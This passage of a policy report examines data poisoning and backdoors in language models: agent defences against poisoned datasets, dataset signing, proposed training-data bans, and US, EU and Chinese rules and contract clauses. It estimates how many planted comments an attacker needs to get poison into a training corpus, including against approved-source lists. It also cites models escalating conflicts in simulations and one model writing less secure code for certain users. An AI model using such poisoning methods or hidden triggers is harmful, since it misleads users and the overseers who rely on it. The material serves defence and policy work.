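5. Consider whether someone may have manipulated it.

The next table covers a second set of 450 runs, with 150 in each row. The "scientist persona" is an instruction to be honest, rigorous and critical. An attack partly succeeded if false results appeared but the agent added a caveat or noticed some of the problem.

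| Instructions | Agent used the poisoned data | Attack fully or partly succeeded | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research request | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Persona and five checks | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona alone, 16.7% of attacks fully succeeded, compared with none when the agents had the five checks. This is a strong result for a few paragraphs of instructions, although zero successes in 150 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and the runs reused the same ten poisoned datasets. The agents wrongly advised against a genuine dataset in three cases (2%).

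The agents' final risk ratings depended most on comparison with other datasets, then on the simple statistics, and less on publications and signs of reputation. This doesn't prove that the first two checks are the most accurate, because the agents produced their final ratings by combining the results of all five. But those two checks examine the data itself, while publications and reputation are closer to provenance because they concern who has vouched for the data. Gyevnár and colleagues expect reputation signals to become less reliable as AI systems produce and use more of what is online.

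The attacks were fairly simple, and the attacker didn't adapt them to the checks. All the datasets were tables on subjects where an agent could find comparable data. The same checks would be much harder to apply to a web crawl. If someone plants a comment about water filters, there are no obvious statistics to calculate and no official version to compare it with.

### Who publishes hashes and signatures

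Several major image datasets now provide hashes. Carlini and colleagues updated img2dataset, the download tool that made 75% of the requests they recorded, so that it can check images against these hashes. Developers still have to turn this option on.

Common Crawl announced a partnership in 2024 to put hashes of its crawls on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, so that anyone could verify that their copy matches the original. Its archive files are already meant to stay fixed, and PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that the organisation can't edit them after publication without breaking their integrity. These measures protect a page only once the crawler has saved it. If the gardening blog already has the planted comment by then, a copy containing the comment will still pass the hash check.

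Signing is further along for models than for datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) helped create a standard for signing models and build it into two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes on NGC. A signed model can still have a backdoor, because the signature only shows that nobody has changed the weights since the publisher signed them.

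Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April and listed datasets as a future goal. Three months later, the SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) presented a way to extend the method to datasets. The technology is therefore available, but the announcements from NVIDIA and OpenSSF describe its use only for models. Hugging Face keeps datasets in version-controlled repositories that identify each revision by a hash, so a developer can require one exact version even if its maintainer hasn't signed it.

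## Deciding whether to ban training on public data

The NSA already advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it. A legal ban would go further, and the main AI rules in the EU, China and the United States don't contain one. The EU's AI Act makes developers summarise their sources, China's standard sets conditions for using them, and the US defence act for 2026 restricts certain developers, not their data. (Other countries may differ, and copyright or privacy law can still rule out particular material.)

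A general ban would be expensive and easy to get around. A ban limited to systems whose failure could kill people makes more sense, but only if it also covers the models those systems are built on.

### Forms a ban could take

| Form | What it would forbid | What it does about poisoning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Training any model on public data | Closes every route through public training data, if it also covers base models and synthetic data | Dishonest insiders, and hostile text that a system reads while it works |
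| Ban for named uses, such as targeting or nuclear command | Using models trained on public data for those jobs | The same, but only where failure does the most harm | General tools that staff use to prepare the same decisions |
| Vetted data only in post-training | Fine-tuning on public examples that nobody has reviewed | Protects the stage where each example carries the most weight | Anything the model learned in pretraining |
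| List of approved sources | Collecting from any other site | Lowers inclusion probability | Approved sites where strangers can write |
| Cut-off date | Training on anything published later | Keeps out newer campaigns | Older poison |
| Ban by country of origin | Using models from certain countries or companies | Keeps out developers who might plant a backdoor themselves | Strangers' poison in every permitted model |

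A full ban would discard a lot of harmless text, such as parliamentary records that strangers can't edit. A better rule would ban only text that strangers can write or change without review.

A ban limited to named uses needs a clear boundary, which is hard to draw. An analyst might ask a permitted chatbot to summarise reports about a village, then enter the summary into a targeting system that the ban covers. A training ban also wouldn't affect software that reads public sources at run time and writes targeting reports from them. A separate reason for caution applies to nuclear command. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulated conflicts in which off-the-shelf models often made decisions that encouraged escalation, and cleaner training data might not change that.

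Vetting only the post-training data takes much less work, because people can read a dataset of 10,000 examples. But it would not have stopped the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents. That backdoor came entirely from pretraining and survived three clean training stages afterwards.

A cut-off date before January 2026 would exclude Poison Fountain and the Reddit group r/poisonai, which both started that month. The date has to apply to the content itself, because a list of image links from 2018 may now lead to newer images. Common Crawl's stored archives suit a cut-off rule better because their contents stay fixed. A model trained under this rule would lack information about later events and newer software, so its developer would probably let it search the web, which exposes it to hostile content in another way.

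### The case for separate military models

Khlaaf and colleagues base their case for separation on traceability. Military systems normally require a complete record of their components, which commercial developers can't supply. Fine-tuning a commercial model on military data doesn't provide that record, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that attackers could bypass any safeguards it adds. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

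This argument rests on the burden of proof, so it doesn't require anyone to have already poisoned a military model. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot can reasonably point to the lack of known attacks, but a buyer of weapons normally expects evidence that the system is safe. Current scanners and behavioural tests can't provide that evidence, because they can find some backdoors but can't rule out others.

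Khlaaf and colleagues also argue for separation because commercial models are trained on personal data, which an adversary could use to identify and target people. Removing personal data from training sets would address that problem, but it would not make the remaining text any less likely to be poisoned, so a legislator should decide which of the two problems a ban is meant to address.

They are more cautious about whether separation would work. They recommend finding out whether anyone can build a military foundation model without commercial sources, and whether it would be more accurate. They accept that such a model would still make mistakes and that an adversary who could see its answers might still extract its training data.

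Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's software acquisition chief, gave a blunter warning at a 2024 conference, saying that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today" (Breaking Defense, *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*). Her claim is too strong if poisoning means deliberate tampering. Commercial models have learned from misinformation and state media, but nobody has shown that all of them were trained on material planted to change their behaviour.

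Swanson thought the problem with chatbots could be fixed by training a language model on verified military data inside a secure network. Swanson worried more about "regular" AI, the algorithms that will inform soldiers' decisions on the battlefield, because an enemy might tamper with the military data used to train them. Swanson did not think the Army's own data had been poisoned, but a ban on public data would do little to prevent such tampering. The Army had asked about a hundred companies how to build and update battlefield models securely, and hardly any had an answer.

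### What the Pentagon is planning

In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarised an MIT Technology Review report on a Pentagon plan to train commercial models on secrets such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until then, commercial language models on classified networks could be used on such material but not trained on it. Training would take place in accredited data centres, and AI company employees would see the data only in rare cases and with security clearance. The Pentagon planned to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

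Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes separate versions for military use. Training would begin with a copy of an existing model, so these versions wouldn't be separate in the sense that Khlaaf and colleagues mean. The existing models would come from companies such as OpenAI and xAI, and they almost certainly learned from the public web. The plan therefore keeps military secrets out of the commercial models, but the military versions would still be built on the commercial models' training data. It also makes leaks more serious, since a model trained on secrets may reveal them to anyone who can question it.

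On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI systems on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Decoder reports that models already on such networks had helped to analyse targets in Iran. Banning models trained on public data from use in targeting would therefore mean withdrawing tools already in use.

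Military leaders know about the risk. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* lists data poisoning among planners' concerns and describes the Pentagon as increasingly dependent on software not designed for war. But according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, the Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater danger. That makes a voluntary separation unlikely soon.

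### What restricted data costs

The Comma models, trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text, give a rough idea of how much ability a developer would lose. Kandpal and colleagues first compared the quality of the text in several datasets by training small, otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens from each. They then trained the full Comma models, with 7 billion parameters, and compared them with other developers' models.

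| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Small models: Comma's data against three other openly licensed datasets | Comma's data did better on every test |
| Small models: Comma's data against FineWeb, which is ordinary web text | FineWeb did better on most tests, but Comma's data won on scientific and scholarly knowledge |
| Comma, 1 trillion tokens, against models of the same size and training budget | Comma did better on more than half of the tests, with a wide lead in coding |
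| Comma, 2 trillion tokens, against Llama 2 and two others with the same budget | Roughly level |
| Comma against Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens | Qwen3 did better on most tests |

Comma matched models from 2023 and 2024, so it was already behind its contemporaries when it came out in June 2025. Qwen3 better shows what developers could do that year, although Kandpal and colleagues stress that a model trained on 18 or 36 times as much data isn't a reliable comparison. Newer techniques may also explain some of Qwen3's lead.

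Most of the lost performance seems to come from having less text. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Comma's developers had to reuse some sources up to 16 times, and they expected that much repetition to give diminishing returns. Beam's developers had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. Quality also matters, but only in certain areas. Comma's data produced weaker results on tests of everyday common sense, probably because it contains few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies or sports. Strangers often comment on such pages, so a developer who wants that knowledge may have to accept some risk of poisoning.

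A ban aimed at poisoning would have to be stricter than Comma's licence rules, which allow wikis, forums and GitHub comments. KL3M, one of the three openly licensed datasets in the first row, is closer to what a security rule might allow because it consists almost entirely of government documents. The small model trained on KL3M did worse on every test than the one trained on Comma's data, so a strict ban would probably reduce model performance more than the Comma results suggest.

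These drawbacks matter much less for a system with one narrow job. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that models built for a specific military task can do it better than general ones. An air force with enough drone footage can recognise vehicles without a model that knows about sports and hobbies. A planning assistant that has to read reports, write summaries and answer unexpected questions is much harder to train on approved material alone.

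Restricting data also changes who could poison it. A developer who can't use the web will depend more on hired writers, data suppliers and the people who grade a model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that graders could plant backdoors or give bad feedback to make the model worse at particular tasks. An attacker can even exploit the order in which a model sees its training data. A stranger on the web has little chance of getting any one comment into a corpus, while a dishonest employee may be able to add a file directly. Outsiders also can't inspect a private corpus for signs of tampering.

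The easiest way around a ban is to start with a model that somebody else trained on public data. If the rule covered only the supplier's own training, the supplier could truthfully say that it used only approved data. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every earlier model in the chain, along with any model that wrote or selected training examples. That would rule out nearly every strong model now available, so a ban that seems modest could turn out to be almost total.

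### When careful publishers block crawlers

Some publishers already restrict access to their public data. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. If publishers with editors and moderators block crawlers more often than others do, developers lose carefully checked text, while propagandists who want AI companies to copy their articles have good reason to let crawlers in.

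Losing a newspaper's archive probably makes a model little more vulnerable to backdoors, because extra clean text does little to dilute them.

The worry is more convincing for false beliefs, which accurate reporting can contradict. Alyukov and colleagues described data voids that affected web search, but a gap in a training corpus could plausibly have a similar effect. Consistent with this, state-scripted articles strongly influenced Llama 2, which had been trained on little other Chinese text.

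Losing good pages could also let more poison through the filters. A developer who wants to keep the corpus the same size has to replace the missing pages, perhaps by lowering the quality threshold. The figures that Graf and colleagues measured for planted comments put a limit on this effect. Their quality filter passed 47.1% of the pages that reached it. If a developer dropped that filter altogether, the inclusion probability would be the product of the remaining stages:

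0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28%

That is about twice the original 0.13%. To get 250 poison documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 88,000 pages instead of 190,000. This is a worst case, because a developer would more likely loosen the filter than remove it.

Blocking can also reduce exposure to poisoning. When a news site with open comments blocks crawlers, the corpus loses its articles but also loses comments where attackers could plant poison. The net effect on the corpus depends on which sites block crawlers and whether the developer can still buy their text. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same archive, one with the blocking publishers' text and one without, and planting the same false claims in both training sets. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to expect that blocking makes models less resistant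 to propaganda and has little effect on their vulnerability to backdoors.

### How far approved sources reduce the odds

A list of approved sources can keep out hostile material that even better filters might miss. *Anti-AI in the Wild* concludes that developers can't rely on tests of surface quality to exclude such material, and need to check either whether the content is correct or where it came from. Checking sources is more practical for billions of pages.

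A list can help by lowering the chance that a planted document gets into the corpus. Making the corpus smaller doesn't provide the benefit. If 250 poison documents are enough to create a backdoor in a model trained on 6 trillion tokens, cutting the corpus to 600 billion tokens doesn't raise the number needed. The first line below uses the estimate by Graf and colleagues for comments on random Common Crawl pages, and the second uses a rate invented for illustration.

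250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

250 ÷ 0.00001 = 25,000,000 pages

A fall from 0.13% to 0.001% therefore makes the attacker's task about 130 times larger. A list could achieve this by excluding most of the sites that accept comments. If planted comments still survived extraction and filtering at the same rate, about 4%, then only one crawled page in 4,000 could both accept comments and be on the list:

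0.00001 ÷ 0.04 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000

The figure of 25 million assumes that the attacker doesn't know which sites are on the approved list. An attacker who has seen the list, or can guess what is on it, would comment only on those sites. Each comment there would still have a 4% chance of getting in, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300. They would have many pages to choose from, since Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents and one in 4,000 of those is about 63 million, though many are copies of the same page.

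An approved list therefore protects well against an attacker who spreads comments at random, but not much against one who studies the list. Keeping the list secret would help a little, but large, respectable sites are easy to guess. Approving only sites that review what strangers write, or stripping out comments before training, would be more effective. If either worked perfectly, the inclusion probability for comments would be zero, however well the attacker knew the list.

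Smaller corpora are also vulnerable because a developer with few sources has to reuse them, as Kandpal and colleagues did. If a source contains 16 poison documents and is repeated 16 times in training, the model trains on poison 256 times. Repeated copies may teach a model less than separate documents do, so this might not be enough to create a backdoor, but it's a reason to check the most heavily reused sources first. For most developers, these would include Wikipedia, and a developer who leaves out most of the web will rely on it more.

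### What existing restrictions cover

The best-known restriction in US law is section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of certain AI from the department's systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The mandatory ban covers AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the investment firm High Flyer, or any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors also may not use this AI in their work for the department. The Secretary can grant exceptions for research, testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, and mission-critical work.

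The Secretary only has to "consider" issuing guidance for other companies that are based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that are on certain US government lists. Some summaries miss this difference, including the law firm WilmerHale's client note, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, which describes the ban as covering AI from all four countries. Kraus describes it correctly. A contractor should read the text itself, because a Chinese model from a company with no link to DeepSeek or High Flyer may still be legal to use.

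Nothing in section 1532 concerns training data, so the ban would cover a DeepSeek model trained entirely on vetted documents but not an American model trained on an unfiltered web crawl. The definition covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any successor, and it is unclear whether that includes a model that an American company has fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. If it doesn't, the ban has the same gap as a training-data ban that doesn't cover base models.

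Restrictions by origin do address one real danger, which is that a dishonest developer may plant a backdoor in its own model. Filtering web data doesn't protect buyers from this, because the developer doesn't need public data to do it. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on relations with China, cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told that it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. This resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone planted it or the model picked it up from slanted text. Excluding the model protects the buyer in either case, but it doesn't stop outsiders from planting the same association in an American model's training data.

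Two other sections of the same act address security more directly. According to WilmerHale, section 1512 gives the Pentagon 180 days to establish an AI security policy that addresses data poisoning, and section 1513 requires security standards for the AI it buys. Both apply whatever country a model comes from.

Pressure for wider restrictions on Chinese models has since grown. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked earlier attempts, but that support for a ban was rising again. One argument was that the government could get companies to drop these models without banning them outright.

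In November, two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees investigated the models' origin, data and training, and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report's recommendations, which have no legal force, include barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the 12 recommendations also include a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials".

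Much of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report is about dependence on China, but it also warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which inherit the original's training without revealing where it came from. The report compares this with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a mobile phone tower. The report also finds that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, which is true of poisoned models from any country.

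Copying between models also complicates any rule based on origin. According to the report, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. A Chinese model trained this way may have inherited flaws from an American one, including any false claims the American model learned from the web, so a buyer can infer very little from the developer's nationality about who wrote the underlying text.

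China regulates data sources as well as developers. Its national standard limits which sources developers may use and requires developers to assess them, so it's closer to an approved list than anything in the US act. Lohn thinks China's requirements reflect a fear that AI systems can carry their designers' worldview, or that developers could trigger hidden behaviour. A poisoned dataset could still pass the source checks, so the standard's separate requirement for backdoor inspections is more directly relevant to poisoning.

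| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Poisoning or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | In force | AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and linked companies in US defence work | Origin |
| Section 1512 | In force | Nothing by itself; requires a security policy for the Pentagon's AI | Poisoning, among other risks |
| House report | Recommendations | Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Mainly origin |
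| China's standard | In force | Sources that developers may train on | Partly poisoning, but also illegal content and licensing |

Of the House report's proposals, the bill of materials could help most against poisoning, depending on what it has to list. If it listed only the models inside a product, a buyer could find out that an assistant is derived from DeepSeek's model. To judge the assistant's exposure to poisoning, the buyer would also need to know what data each model was trained on, including the American models.

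## Making suppliers answer for training data in contracts and law

A contract can oblige a supplier to fix a product if a model inside it turns out to be poisoned, whereas a bill of materials would only list the models. A contract can also require the supplier to disclose sources, screen data and report problems, even if the buyer never sees the training data. But it can't give a supplier knowledge it doesn't have, and a company that builds on someone else's model may know little more about that model's training than its customer does.

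The main US example is a contract clause that took effect in October 2026. It comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government. Most of the clause's rules protect the data that agencies put into an AI system, and they do much less to protect agencies from what the system had already learned in training.

### What a buyer can demand

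| Demand | Could a supplier truthfully promise it? | How a buyer could discover a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of sources | Yes, for data it collected itself. For a base model, it can pass on only what the developer has disclosed | A leak, a lawsuit, or a model that completes distinctive text from an undisclosed source |
| Warranty about screening | Yes, if it promises to run named checks. No, if it promises that the data contains no poison | An auditor repeats the checks on a stored copy of the data |
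| Audit rights | Yes, for its own data and records, but rarely for a base model | The supplier refuses access, or the files don't match their recorded hashes |
| Testing rights | Yes | The supplier blocks the tests, or supplies a different version for testing |
| Notice of incidents | Yes, for incidents it knows about | Usually from somebody else, such as a researcher or another customer |
| The same duties for subcontractors | Only if they agree to sign | The buyer reads the subcontracts |
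| Replacement of a poisoned model | Yes, if another model can do the job | The supplier misses the deadline |
| Retraining | Only if it trained the model and kept clean checkpoints | The bad behaviour returns in tests |

The wording of the screening warranty matters because a supplier can truthfully promise to run a particular filter and scanner and hand over the results, but it can't know that a corpus of trillions of tokens contains no poison. Filters miss well-written poisoned text, and scanners miss some backdoors. A buyer might still ask for a "no poison" promise as insurance, with the supplier paying if the promise proves false. An honest supplier would then charge for the risk or refuse to sign.

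Testing rights are the easiest to enforce because they don't depend on what the supplier knows. Poisoned models score normally on generic benchmarks, so a buyer would do better to test the system with the names of its own offices, file paths and regular correspondents, since these are the triggers its staff would enter unknowingly.

Few suppliers could provide retraining as a remedy. A company that only adapted someone else's model would lack the machines and earlier checkpoints needed. For most buyers, a tested replacement model is more useful.

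### From the March draft to the clause in force

GSA released a first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and a heavily revised one on 17 June, and more than 75 comments followed. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately.

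The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and officers may add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to include it in a November update to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The wording may change again, because formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

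| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities", which it left undefined | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document tools |
| The model's own training data | No duty to disclose its sources or screen it | No deliberate partisan bias through "training data selection" | "Reasonable efforts" to train and configure the model for accuracy |
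| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice that someone has broken the clause | No separate duty | 72 hours, for any known breach | 72 hours, for a material breach |
| Notice of a change that makes the output materially worse | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
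| Power to suspend the system | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The June draft also added protections for contractors. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a contractor would get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before owing removal costs, and would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. A developer could plausibly argue that its list of training sources is a trade secret, so the disclosure protection may limit what an agency can learn about poisoning.

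### What the clause does about training data

Both drafts barred contractors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers. That keeps an agency's documents out of other customers' models, but it has no effect on hostile material already in a model when the agency buys it.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not require anyone to disclose the sources of a model's training data, screen them or report poisoning of them. On request, a contractor had to provide "existing commercial documentation", such as a developer's published description of the model and its known biases. If the developer had never described its web sources, this wording gave the contractor no reason to find out about them.

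The draft required a report within 72 hours of any confirmed or suspected security incident, which federal cybersecurity law defines as an event that unlawfully endangers information or an information system. That definition would easily cover a hacker altering a contractor's training files, but it might not cover a misleading comment that a crawler collected two years before the contract, since posting the comment may have been legal.

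The June draft mentioned the choice of training data only as a way for a contractor to introduce political bias on purpose. That wording would not have covered a comment planted by a stranger, because the contractor wouldn't have intended the result. Even so, ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) objected that every developer has to select training data intentionally, since nobody can train on everything. The association, which represents small technology companies, wanted GSA to exempt ordinary decisions made in good faith.

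GSA dropped the wording about partisan judgments. The clause in force requires reasonable efforts "to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. An agency could argue that a contractor who trained on unscreened web pages had not made reasonable efforts. The contractor could reply that it only configured a model that someone else had trained. Will's summary of the clause mentions no specific duty to screen training data or report poisoning, so an agency that wants those protections should write them into its own contract.

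The clause also defines a "fully open model" as one whose developer has published its training data, code and weights. Contractors who use one don't have to pass on certain rules about foreign control. Olmo 3 probably qualifies, but a model with public weights and private training data doesn't. Agencies and outside researchers can search the published data for poison, though they may not have done so.

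One of the questions GSA asked in June was whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign ownership or control where changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". That describes what a backdoor does, but rules about ownership don't keep out poisoned data from the public web.

### What contractors objected to

Contractors mainly complained that GSA would hold them responsible for things they couldn't see. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explained that a company that integrates or merely uses a model can't access the model's training data, which the developer treats as proprietary. ACT added that contractors can't audit how a third party trained an open-weight model. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called GSA's approach "fundamentally flawed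 and irrational" and asked the agency to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

An integrator can't inspect training data it doesn't have. That is a good reason not to make it certify the data, but a weaker reason to excuse it from all responsibility, because it chose the base model and could have chosen one with better records. It can also charge more to cover the risk, which its customer can't reduce after signing.

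Some of the coalition's proposals would have left the government with most of the cost of a poisoned base model. The coalition wanted to excuse contractors when a breach resulted from a model provider's refusal to disclose information or change its standard terms. It also wanted contractors to pay removal costs under the bias rules only if the problem was connected to something they had done or failed to do. A backdoor from pretraining would usually have no such connection. The developer would have no contract with the agency, and the contractor could say it had configured everything correctly.

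Developers of open models made the opposite complaint. Nvidia argued that the June draft would impose duties on publishers who never receive government data and may not know that the government uses their models. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

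GSA largely adopted it. This makes sense for confidentiality, since a company that never receives an agency's files can't leak them. It works badly for poisoning, because the developer knows the most about the training data whether or not it handles the agency's files. If the developer runs the model for the contractor, it processes the agency's documents and the duties can apply to it. If the contractor downloads the weights and runs the model on its own servers, the developer never receives those documents, so it owes the agency nothing under the clause and doesn't have to answer its questions.

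Contractors also worried about how many notices they would have to send. The June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" a system's trustworthiness, security or operation. ACT pointed out that modern software can change many times a day. The coalition objected to reporting every known breach, however small, and GSA narrowed that duty to material breaches.

The coalition objected that the June draft relied on the general definition of a security incident, and it asked GSA to define incidents specific to language models. Such a definition would have helped buyers too. If it included suspected poisoning of training data, contractors would know what to report, and the uncertainty about planted web pages would be settled.

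ACT also objected to the government's right to test models with secret benchmarks, because a contractor could fail without knowing what the agency had measured. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the agency to explain the basis for a termination. Keeping the exact questions secret still seems sensible, because a supplier could otherwise train its model to pass them. ACT accepted that concern and asked for a general description of the tests when the parties sign. For backdoors, an agency could promise to test for "changes in behaviour linked to particular names or phrases" without revealing which names or phrases.

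Reactions to the final version were warmer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "a significant improvement", according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*. But much of the praise was for the retreat from political neutrality rules and the clearer protection of government data, and neither change makes a model's training data safer.

### Duties in law

Legislation can give a buyer a reason to ask for these terms, or create a duty where the contract has none. The US defence act for 2026 gives the Pentagon such a reason. Section 1512 requires an AI security policy, which was due in June 2026. Section 1513 requires security standards that cover supply-chain risks, including poisoned data, and the Pentagon must then add them to its procurement rules. Both sections instruct the Pentagon, so a supplier normally has a duty only once the standards appear in a rule or contract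 that binds it.

Senate bill S. 4656 addresses notice more directly by listing the poisoning of training data among reportable incidents. If enacted, it could remove some of the doubt that GSA's drafts left about what counts as an incident. The bill creates no duty unless it becomes law, so a buyer who wants notice of poisoning should require it in the contract. Either way, a supplier can't report poisoning it hasn't discovered.

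Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to make high-risk AI systems resistant to attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and on pretrained components. The duty therefore covers poison inherited from a base model, and a supplier can't meet it just by checking its own fine-tuning data.

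The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those that assess claims for public benefits. The new date for systems built into products with their own EU safety rules is 2 August 2028. A buyer who needs protection before these dates has to get it through the contract.

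"Where appropriate" also leaves room for argument about how much screening is enough. The supplier's duty is to take suitable measures, so a backdoor that got through wouldn't automatically prove a breach of the law. A contract can be more precise by naming the required checks.

### An agency buys a document-analysis model

Suppose a federal agency buys a tool that summarises inspection reports and flags safety violations. The contractor starts with an open-weight model trained on the public web, fine-tunes it on example reports and runs it on the contractor's own servers. GSA's clause covers the tool, but the developer of the base model never handles the agency's documents, so the clause's duties don't apply to that developer.

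The agency could add the following obligations, after checking that the clause allows them. They are a plain-language starting point for its lawyers.

| Obligation | Can the agency verify it? |
|---|---|
| "Name the exact version of the base model, and every other model that wrote or selected your training data. Give us what their developers have disclosed about their sources." | Partly. Hashes can confirm the version of the base model, but an unnamed model that wrote some of the examples would be hard to detect. |
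| "Keep a signed copy of all the data you used for fine-tuning, and let our auditor examine it." | Mostly. The auditor can check that the files haven't changed, but not easily that the set is complete. |
| "Run the checks listed in this contract on that data and on the finished model. Send us every result, including failures." | Yes. The auditor can run them again. |
| "Let us test the system we actually use, at any time, with our own documents." | Yes. |
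| "Tell us within 72 hours if you learn that the base model or any training data may be poisoned, even if nobody has touched our data." | Only in part. The agency may never find out what the contractor knew. |
| "Put the same duties on anyone you pay to train or alter the model. Tell us which developers have not agreed to them." | Mostly. The agency can read the subcontracts, but could miss an undisclosed subcontractor. |
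| "Keep a second model ready. If we find a backdoor, replace the first within ten working days at your own expense, whatever the cause." | Yes. The agency can require a rehearsal every year. |
| "Keep a record of which version of the model processed each report, and give us a copy before you delete anything." | Yes. The agency can ask for samples. |

The second model should come from a different developer and have different training data where possible. Two versions of the same base model could share a backdoor.

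A year later, an inspector notices that the summaries leave out serious violations whenever a report names a certain company. The agency suspends the tool, which the clause allows it to do at any time. It then has to find out where the behaviour came from, because most of the contractor's liability depends on the answer.

The auditor can give the same reports to the original base model, because the contractor recorded the exact version. If the base model leaves out the same violations for that company and not for others, the problem probably came from pretraining. If it doesn't, the fine-tuning data is the most likely source, although the base model might be too poor at summarising inspection reports to reveal the backdoor. The auditor can then search the 10,000 fine-tuning examples for the company's name.

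| Finding | Where the cost falls under the added obligations |
|---|---|
| The poison was in the fine-tuning data, and the contractor had skipped a promised check that would have caught it | The contractor replaces the model and is liable for losses caused by the breach |
| The poison was in the fine-tuning data, but the contractor had run every check | The contractor replaces the model; the agency bears its other losses |
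| The poison was in the base model, and the contractor had no warning | The contractor replaces the model; the agency bears its other losses |
| The poison was in the base model, and the contractor had ignored a warning | The contractor replaces the model and is liable for losses that prompt notice would have prevented |
| Nobody can establish the source | The contractor replaces the model; the agency would struggle to recover anything else |

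The developer of the base model probably pays nothing in any of these cases, because the agency has no contract with it and licences for open weights commonly disclaim warranties. Whoever poisoned the data may be impossible to identify.

GSA's clause alone would give the agency a weaker position. Suspending the tool is easy, but to recover removal costs the agency would first have to terminate the order for cause, and a backdoor that nobody could reasonably have found may not be a breach. Suppose the agency does prove a breach and spends $800,000 on removing the tool:

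Most the contractor could owe for removal: 25% × $2,000,000 = $500,000

Removal costs left with the agency: $800,000 − $500,000 = $300,000

If the agency can't prove a breach, it could have to pay the whole $800,000.

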